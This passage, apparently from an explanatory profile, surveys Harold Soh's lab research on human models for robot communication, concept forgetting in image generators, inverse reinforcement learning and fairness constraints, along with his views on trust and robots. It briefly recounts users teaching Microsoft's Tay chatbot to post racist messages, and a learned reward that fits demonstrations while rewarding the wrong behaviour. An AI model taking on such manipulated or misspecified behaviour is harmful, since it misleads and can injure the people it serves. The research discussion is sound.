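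The robot first learns the task by reinforcement learning, which means by trial, error and reward. It ends up with a compressed description z of the current situation, a prediction of how z will change after an action and what its sensors would then show, and a policy π that chooses actions. To turn this into a model of a person, Chen and colleagues add small adjustable parts that they call implants. A perceptual implant changes what the model receives, for example by removing cars that are too far away for the driver to see in fog. A policy implant changes how it acts. Chen and colleagues leave everything else as it was and choose the implants' settings to minimise

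−Σₜ log π(aₜ | zₜ)

where aₜ is what the person did at time t and zₜ is the situation as the adapted model would perceive it. The sum is small when the model gives high probability to the person's actual choices.

To plan a message, the robot runs both models together. The human model picks an action, and the robot's own model predicts what happens next and what its sensors would show. The perceptual implant removes what the person would miss, the robot adds the message it is considering, and the human model updates its beliefs before choosing again. After simulating many possible futures, the robot picks the messages ω with the highest value of

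J = E[Σₜ γᵗ (r(zₜ) − C(ωₜ))]

Here r is the reward for doing the task well, C is the cost of communicating, and γ makes later steps count for less. In the paper's main example, a driver in fog has a slowing car ahead and a fast one approaching from behind. The robot highlights the car ahead on the windscreen display and gives a spoken warning about the one behind, which a highlight couldn't show. It doesn't mention a third car that makes little difference to what the driver should do.

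Chen and colleagues first tested this on simulated people, built from recordings of ten real people per task. Behavioural cloning, which learns to copy recorded actions, predicted those actions better than MIRROR, but its messages were less useful. Learning to copy people's actions is apparently not enough to predict how they'll respond to new information, so a model of a person should be tested on the task it will be used for. MIRROR learned good models from as few as four demonstrations. In a search-and-rescue task, a rival method called SQIL did slightly better, but only by communicating a great deal and revealing nearly the whole map.

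In the main study, 21 people drove along a foggy motorway in a simulator. They drove six rounds without help, then six with each of three assistants in varying order. They had significantly fewer collisions with MIRROR than with no help or with an assistant based on behavioural cloning. The rounds without help always came first, so the comparison with no help has the same weakness as Soh's wheelchair trial, but the comparison between assistants doesn't.

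The third assistant used the same kind of human model but tried to make the driver's beliefs match the robot's, whether or not this helped with the driving. It communicated more than five times as much as MIRROR without significantly improving performance, and kept telling people that there was no car behind them. Fourteen participants were most comfortable with MIRROR, and 18 would have chosen it for a long drive. The others chose the third assistant, and one of them "felt annoyed and safe at the same time". A few found MIRROR so quiet that they weren't sure it was working. Messages that don't help with the task may still help people judge whether they can rely on the robot.

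The method depends on the person being reasonably similar to the robot, and Chen and colleagues had no way to measure in advance how similar is enough. The same behaviour can also have several explanations. A driver who fails to brake may not have seen the car, or may have seen it and decided to carry on, and researchers can't always tell from the data which implant should account for the behaviour.

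Language models offer another way to avoid collecting so much data, because they have already learned from a vast amount of human-written text. In *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Human Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), Bowen Zhang and Soh tested language models on benchmark datasets without training them on examples of the task. They then used them to plan a robot's actions in a simulated version of the table-clearing task and in a new experiment where a robot passed utensils to people.

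Soh took up the broader idea in a talk in May 2025 at ICRA, a major robotics conference. ICRA's *Keynote Sessions* (2025) lists the talk as "A Foundation Model for HRI?" A foundation model is a large model, such as a language model, that learns from broad data and can serve many purposes. CLeAR Lab describes the talk's subject as a foundation model for agents in embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through a physical body.

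Soh has also worked on affective computing, the study of systems that recognise or reason about emotions. In a 2019 paper, he, Desmond Ong, Jamil Zaki and Noah Goodman proposed using probabilistic programming in this field. Researchers write a theory as a program containing random choices, and general-purpose software infers the likely causes of what they observe. *IEEE Transactions on Affective Computing* named the paper one of its five best in 2022.

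### Forgetting concepts and noticing unfamiliar inputs

The lab's machine-learning research often doesn't involve robots. *Selective Amnesia* (2023), by the doctoral student Alvin Heng and Soh, presents a way to make an image generator forget something its owner doesn't want it to produce, such as a particular concept. Retraining the generator from scratch without the unwanted images would take a lot of computation. The paper instead adapts a method from continual learning, which usually tries to stop a model from forgetting old tasks as it learns new ones.

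The method divides the training data into a part to forget, D_f, and a part to remember, D_r. The original model's settings, θ, reflect both. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the settings based on D_r alone:

log p(θ | D_r) = log p(θ | D_f, D_r) − log p(D_f | θ) + constant

The first term on the right favours settings close to those of the trained model, and the second favours settings that make the unwanted data unlikely. Together they favour a model that has lost one concept but otherwise changed as little as possible.

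Many image generators, however, give only a lower bound on the likelihood p(D_f | θ), and reducing that bound doesn't guarantee that the likelihood falls too. Heng and Soh therefore train the model to respond to requests for the unwanted concept with a replacement chosen by the user. To preserve the remaining concepts, the method uses generative replay, in which the model trains on examples of them that it has generated itself. Because the method redirects requests, the model may still retain the concept even when the usual request no longer produces it.

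Heng was also first author of a NeurIPS 2024 paper on recognising inputs unlike the data a system is meant to handle. Soh's Gaussian processes flagged such inputs automatically, but most deep networks do not. The paper uses a diffusion model, which generates images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Running the process in reverse turns an image into noise along a path. According to CLeAR Lab, the method measures how fast this path changes and how much it curves, and performs competitively with other detectors using a single model trained without labels. A robot that detects an unfamiliar input this way could stop or ask for help. Heng's *Know When to Abstain* (2025) covers the next step, deciding when a classifier should decline to answer.

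Other work applies generative models to robots. LTLDoG (2024) generates movements that satisfy rules about what must happen and in what order, and DOPPLER (2025) lets a robot plan long tasks and change the plan along the way. The lab's navigation system GeNIE won the Earth Rover Challenge at ICRA 2025. Yaqi Xie's earlier research on building logical rules into neural networks helped a robot learn a cooking task from demonstrations.

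The lab's ICML 2026 paper, *Conflict-Aware Additive Guidance for Flow Models under Compositional Rewards* (2026), deals with several goals at once. A flow model generates a sample by moving random noise along a learned velocity v until it looks like the training data. Guidance changes the velocity to favour samples that score well on a set of rewards. A quick approximation of the right change works less well where the rewards pull in different directions, as they might if a robot's shortest route ran close to a person. The paper's solution is

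v′ = v + (1 − w) g_approx + w g_ψ

where g_approx is the quick approximation and g_ψ is a small network that learns a more accurate correction. The weight w depends on how far the rewards conflict at that point, so the method relies on the learned correction mainly where the approximation is likely to fail. This costs extra computation, but less than calculating exact guidance.

### Funding, students and posts

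Soh's curriculum vitae, from about late 2023, lists ten grants. The table gives the larger ones.

| Project | Soh's role | Years | Project total (S$ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The "Other Me": AI assistance for people | Co-investigator, under David Hsu | 2021–2025 | 9.55 |
| Centre for Advanced Robotics Technology Innovation | Co-investigator | 2021–2026 | 7.25 |
| Trust to Train and Train to Trust | Co-investigator | 2021–2025 | 6.09 |
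| Human Robot Interaction Phase 1 | Co-investigator | 2019–2023 | 5.75 |
| AiSkin and AiSkin 2a | Co-investigator, under Benjamin Tee | 2018–2022 | 3.52 |
| Advancing Safe Human-Robot Interaction | Lead | 2023–2025 | 2.23 |
| Assistive AI with Artificial Theories of Mind and Body | Lead | 2019–2023 | 0.75 |

He also led two education ministry grants of S$180,000 each. The projects he led account for about S$3.3 million of the S$35.5 million total. The large shared projects involve many other researchers, so the totals are a poor measure of his own lab's budget. The "Theories of Mind and Body" grant funded MIRROR. Soh told AI Singapore that the grant had helped the lab produce enough work to apply for larger ones.

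Abdul Fatir Ansari, the lab's first doctoral graduate, went to Amazon as an applied research scientist. Xie became a research fellow at Carnegie Mellon University, and Sreejith Balakrishnan, whose thesis was on value alignment, joined a startup working on trustworthy AI. Kaiqi Chen completed his doctorate in March 2025. Fuqiang Gu, a postdoctoral researcher in the lab, became a professor at Chongqing University, and Shuyue Hu, also a postdoctoral researcher, became a research scientist at Shanghai AI Lab.

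Soh was programme co-chair of the HRI conference in 2024. He is senior associate editor of the *ACM Transactions on Human-Robot Interaction* and an associate editor of the *International Journal of Robotics Research*. In 2023 he received an Early Career Spotlight from the RSS conference. He won his faculty's teaching award every academic year from 2017/18 to 2020/21, and the university-wide award in 2021 and 2022.

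Soh was an assistant professor in late 2023 and an associate professor by May 2026. NUS AI Lab's *Embodied AI* lists him as the investigator on projects about touch, models of other people, and learning from sensors that may be unreliable.

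## What Soh has said about trust, values and robots in daily life, 2020 to 2026

In March 2020 Soh told NUS Computing that his lab was working towards mutual trust calibration, in which people know when to trust robots and robots know when to trust people. He expects this to help people and robots work well together over the long run. Some drivers trust Tesla's Autopilot too much and fall asleep with it on. The NUS Computing article's example of too little trust is from 1923, when a US Navy navigator distrusted the new technique of radio direction-finding and estimated his position from speed and heading instead. Seven destroyers ran aground at Honda Point in California, and 23 sailors died.

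The experiments Soh described all measured people's trust in robots, and he gave no example of a robot deciding whether to trust a person. The wheelchair from his doctorate comes closer, since it had to decide when to take over from its driver.

He explained his views more fully in an interview that Discovering Academia published on 5 April 2024. The interview probably took place in 2023, because Soh says he had just been at ICRA, which is usually in May or June.

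In the interview, he argues that robots need an intuitive psychology. People have an intuitive sense of physics, which lets a Jenga player see that the tower is about to fall. They have a similar sense of what others want and believe, and of how others will react to a remark. Soh thinks a robot should start with some general knowledge of this kind and then get to know each person by interacting with them. Fixed rules won't work because people differ. Social norms also change, as they did when smartphones spread, so a robot has to keep adapting. While it learns, it should avoid putting people at risk or breaking social norms unnecessarily.

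### Whose values, and how to infer them

Even a robot with clear instructions has to make many small decisions for itself. Soh gives the example of a robot that looks after children for an afternoon. The parent wants them well fed, entertained and unhurt, but may never have thought to specify how much each goal matters. The robot may have all three goals and still rank entertainment above food. It might keep the children amused for two or three hours without feeding them enough, or give them popcorn and candy because that makes them happy.

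The children might prefer the candy, so Soh asks whose values a robot should follow, given that cultures differ and so do the people within them. He treats this as separate from the technical problem of finding out what someone values. People often say one thing and do another, so a robot has to work out which to go by. It also has to infer goals and constraints that nobody has stated. Soh told Discovering Academia that better techniques would be only part of the answer, and that people would also have to learn how to work with robots.

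Both problems belong to value alignment, which means getting a machine to pursue what the people it serves want or value. Soh had already worked on them with his doctoral student Sreejith Balakrishnan.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, which a programmer writes to give points for good results. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain someone's behaviour. There are usually many such functions. For example, adding two points to every step of a task changes all the scores but not which behaviour is best. Many earlier methods return only one function. *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization* (Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) presents BO-IRL, a method that looks for several.

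To test a reward function with settings θ, BO-IRL works out the best behaviour under it, π\*, and calculates how badly this fits the demonstrations:

L(θ) = −Σ [log π\*(sₜ, aₜ) + log P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)]

π\*(sₜ, aₜ) is the probability of taking the demonstrator's action aₜ in situation sₜ, and P is the probability of the situation that followed. A low L means a good fit. Working out the best behaviour for each θ is slow, so BO-IRL can't try them all. It uses Bayesian optimisation, in which a Gaussian process predicts L for untested values of θ from the results for those already tested. It next tests the θ with the largest expected improvement on the best result so far.

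The team's first attempt failed because standard kernels treat settings as similar only if they are close together. Two reward functions that differ by a constant can be far apart and still have exactly the same L. Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore compare reward functions by a different number:

ρ(θ) = exp(R(τ)) / [exp(R(τ)) + Σ exp(R(τ′))]

R(τ) is the total reward that θ gives to a demonstration τ, and the sum covers random sequences of actions, τ′, with the same starting point and length. A high ρ means that the reward function gives the demonstration a much higher total reward than random behaviour. Adding a constant to the reward at every step multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same amount, so ρ stays the same and the method treats the original and altered reward functions as equivalent. Each reward function has one ρ per demonstration.

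The team tested BO-IRL on a grid where an agent collects coins, the road network of Borlänge in Sweden, a maze, and a simulated robot arm reaching for a target. For the first three, the table gives the share of runs in which the learned reward led to behaviour as good as the demonstrator's, followed by the average number of iterations this took.

| Method | Coin grid | Road network | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
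| BO-IRL with ρ | 70%, 16.0 | 100%, 2.0 | 80%, 51.4 |
| BO-IRL with a standard kernel (RBF) | 50%, 30.0 | 80%, 9.5 | 20%, 28 |
| Bayesian IRL | 80%, 630.5 | 80%, 98 | not available |
| Adversarial IRL | 70%, 70.4 | 100%, 80 | 80%, 90.0 |

Bayesian IRL, an older method that also returns a range of answers, did slightly better than BO-IRL on the grid but needed about 40 times as many iterations. Adversarial IRL is harder to compare. It needs more iterations but takes less computing time, because it returns a single answer and only approximates the best behaviour. On the road network, where the demonstrations were artificial, BO-IRL found a range of answers, because any reward function with the right balance between travel time and left turns explained the routes.

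A more serious problem appeared in the robot arm task, where BO-IRL had to learn, among other things, how close the gripper must get to the target to count as having reached it. At iteration 11 it found a short distance, which captures the purpose of the task. At iteration 90 it found a much longer distance that fit the demonstrations better but rewarded the arm for being anywhere in a large area around the target. The arm's success rate fell in the later iterations.

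A reward function can therefore fit someone's behaviour better and still be further from what they want. BO-IRL helps by showing several candidates, but a person has to choose among them. A wrong choice is easy to spot with a robot arm. A childminding robot, however, might watch weeks of ordinary meals that fit many different rankings of food and fun, and those rankings would lead to different actions only on an unusual afternoon. The method also learns only from what demonstrators do and assumes they act close to optimally, so if an exhausted parent hands out candy, the inferred reward function would tend to give candy a high value.

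Balakrishnan and colleagues also warn about misuse, because BO-IRL puts no limits on what people can teach a robot. They recall Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post racist messages, and point out that a robot could also cause physical harm. They suggest future work on verification and on ways to enforce constraints.

### Fairness as a limit on decisions

Balakrishnan, Bi and Soh (2022), in *SCALES*, use constraints to make automated decisions fairer. Their framework doesn't learn anyone's values. People choose a fairness principle, and SCALES turns it into a limit on the policy π that makes the decisions:

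maximise J_R(π), subject to J_C(π) < d

J_R is the total reward the policy can expect, J_C measures its unfairness, and d is the most unfairness allowed.

Many fairness principles concern cause and effect. To measure how gender affects a decision, SCALES uses a causal model to estimate what would have happened if only the person's gender had been different. It can count all the ways gender affects the decision or only some of them. A government might rule out a direct effect but accept one that comes from differences in health. Other principles change the reward, such as the rule that a decision is only as good as its result for the worst-off person.

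In the main test, an imaginary government decides who gets subsidised healthcare. It weighs the benefit to each person against the cost, which is higher for women. The policy with the highest reward gave the subsidy to almost all men and no women. The team then tried five fairness principles, and at least three of them led to policies that treated men and women equally by refusing everyone. Limiting the gap in average benefit between men and women worked better. Women became more likely than men to get the subsidy, and the total reward fell by about 20%.

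The formulas printed in the paper don't explain these results. According to them, a subsidy never adds more to a person's benefit than it costs the government, so even the policy with no fairness limit should refuse almost everyone. The paper probably contains a misprint, and its exact figures are hard to rely on. But refusing everyone would satisfy a rule against treating men and women differently, whatever the formulas were.

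A second test involved ten rounds of decisions about two people. Limiting the average gap between their benefits still allowed larger gaps in some rounds, so the team also tried limiting the gap in every round. The third test used data from COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to assess the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Three rules against racial bias all reduced the difference in detention rates between two racial groups. Completely ignoring race reduced the difference the most but also lost the most reward. Under every rule, raising the penalty for releasing someone who reoffended put more people in detention.

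SCALES lets people see what a principle would lead to before they adopt it. They still have to choose the principle, the limit d and the size of any penalties, and they need a causal model that includes everything important. SCALES can therefore inform a debate about whose values to follow without settling it. Balakrishnan and colleagues hoped to apply SCALES to human-robot interaction, but none of these tests involved a robot.

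### Cars, jobs and human contact

Soh used self-driving cars to explain to Discovering Academia how too much trust can turn into too little. Some drivers trust a car to handle conditions it wasn't designed for and stop paying attention. When accidents follow, the public decides that the technology is unreliable. Soh thinks the truth is in between, and that people need experience with these cars to use them appropriately. He sees a benefit even when the driver has to keep watching the road, because watching takes less effort than driving. Cruise control helps in a similar way. The lower effort may also make it easier for drivers to stop paying attention.

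Soh's main worry about jobs is the pace of change. New kinds of work may appear, but people could lose their jobs and their sense of purpose before they have time to learn the skills they need. He wants society to manage the change carefully, though he didn't propose a policy. He hopes robots will take over dull, repetitive work and leave people free for more creative things. When an interviewer suggested that simple manual work can make people happy, Soh distinguished between doing it for pleasure and having to repeat it for a living.

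Soh would be dismayed if robots replaced much of the contact between people. He saw no harm in using AI as a sounding board for mental health, but worried that it could become a barrier to communication instead of a channel for it. He was trying out ChatGPT as a teaching assistant for students who have questions at one or two in the morning, when no human assistant is awake. He also liked an interviewer's example of software that shows a professor, during the course, where a class is struggling. That software clearly helps people communicate. The night-time assistant could help or hinder communication, depending on whether students also stop asking people questions during the day.

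In the interview and in his comments to NUS Computing and AI Singapore, Soh doesn't discuss catastrophic risk from AI, a pause in AI development, or AI regulation. No statement by him on these subjects was found, and his silence is not evidence of a position.

### From factories to homes

Soh expects almost everyone to have a robot eventually, as happened with cars and smartphones, but he declined to say when. He thinks humanoid robots will start in factories, where it is easier to ensure safety, then move to warehouses, hospital deliveries and supermarkets. He expects them to reach homes last, because homes are untidy and unpredictable, and children might torment the robots. *AI humanoid robots to be deployed with Home Team officers by 2028* (Sun, 2026) describes Singapore's plan for humanoids to work with public-safety officers by 2028. They could be sent to chemical leaks and blast sites,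 which are much less controlled than factories, though trained officers would be working with them.

Soh, whose lab now studies care for older people, said that robots for everyday care worked well in labs but were far from ready for real homes. His lab's robot arm can hold a fork to feed someone but isn't strong enough to lift a person. A stronger arm would cost more, and its motors could injure the person it was lifting.

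He was similarly cautious about cleaning robots in Singapore's food centres. NUS Computing's *A table that cleans itself?* quotes undated comments he made to the broadcaster CNA after his promotion to associate professor. A robot there would need dexterous hands and good balance, and would have to move and stop at the right times to avoid annoying or injuring customers. "Robots today struggle with both," he said.

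In May 2026 Soh spoke to the *South China Morning Post* about Singapore's ambition to lead in physical AI, meaning robots and other autonomous systems that work in the real world. NUS Computing's *Robots at Singapore's AI Zone to Clean, Patrol and Deliver Goods* (2026) quotes him as saying that Singapore was already a trusted international hub, with strong institutions, plenty of technical talent and experience of using technology in complex urban environments. Singapore was preparing to test robots in such an environment at Punggol Digital District, where a testbed was due to open later that year, according to JTC's *Singapore government and 8 industry leaders to research, test and deploy* (2026).
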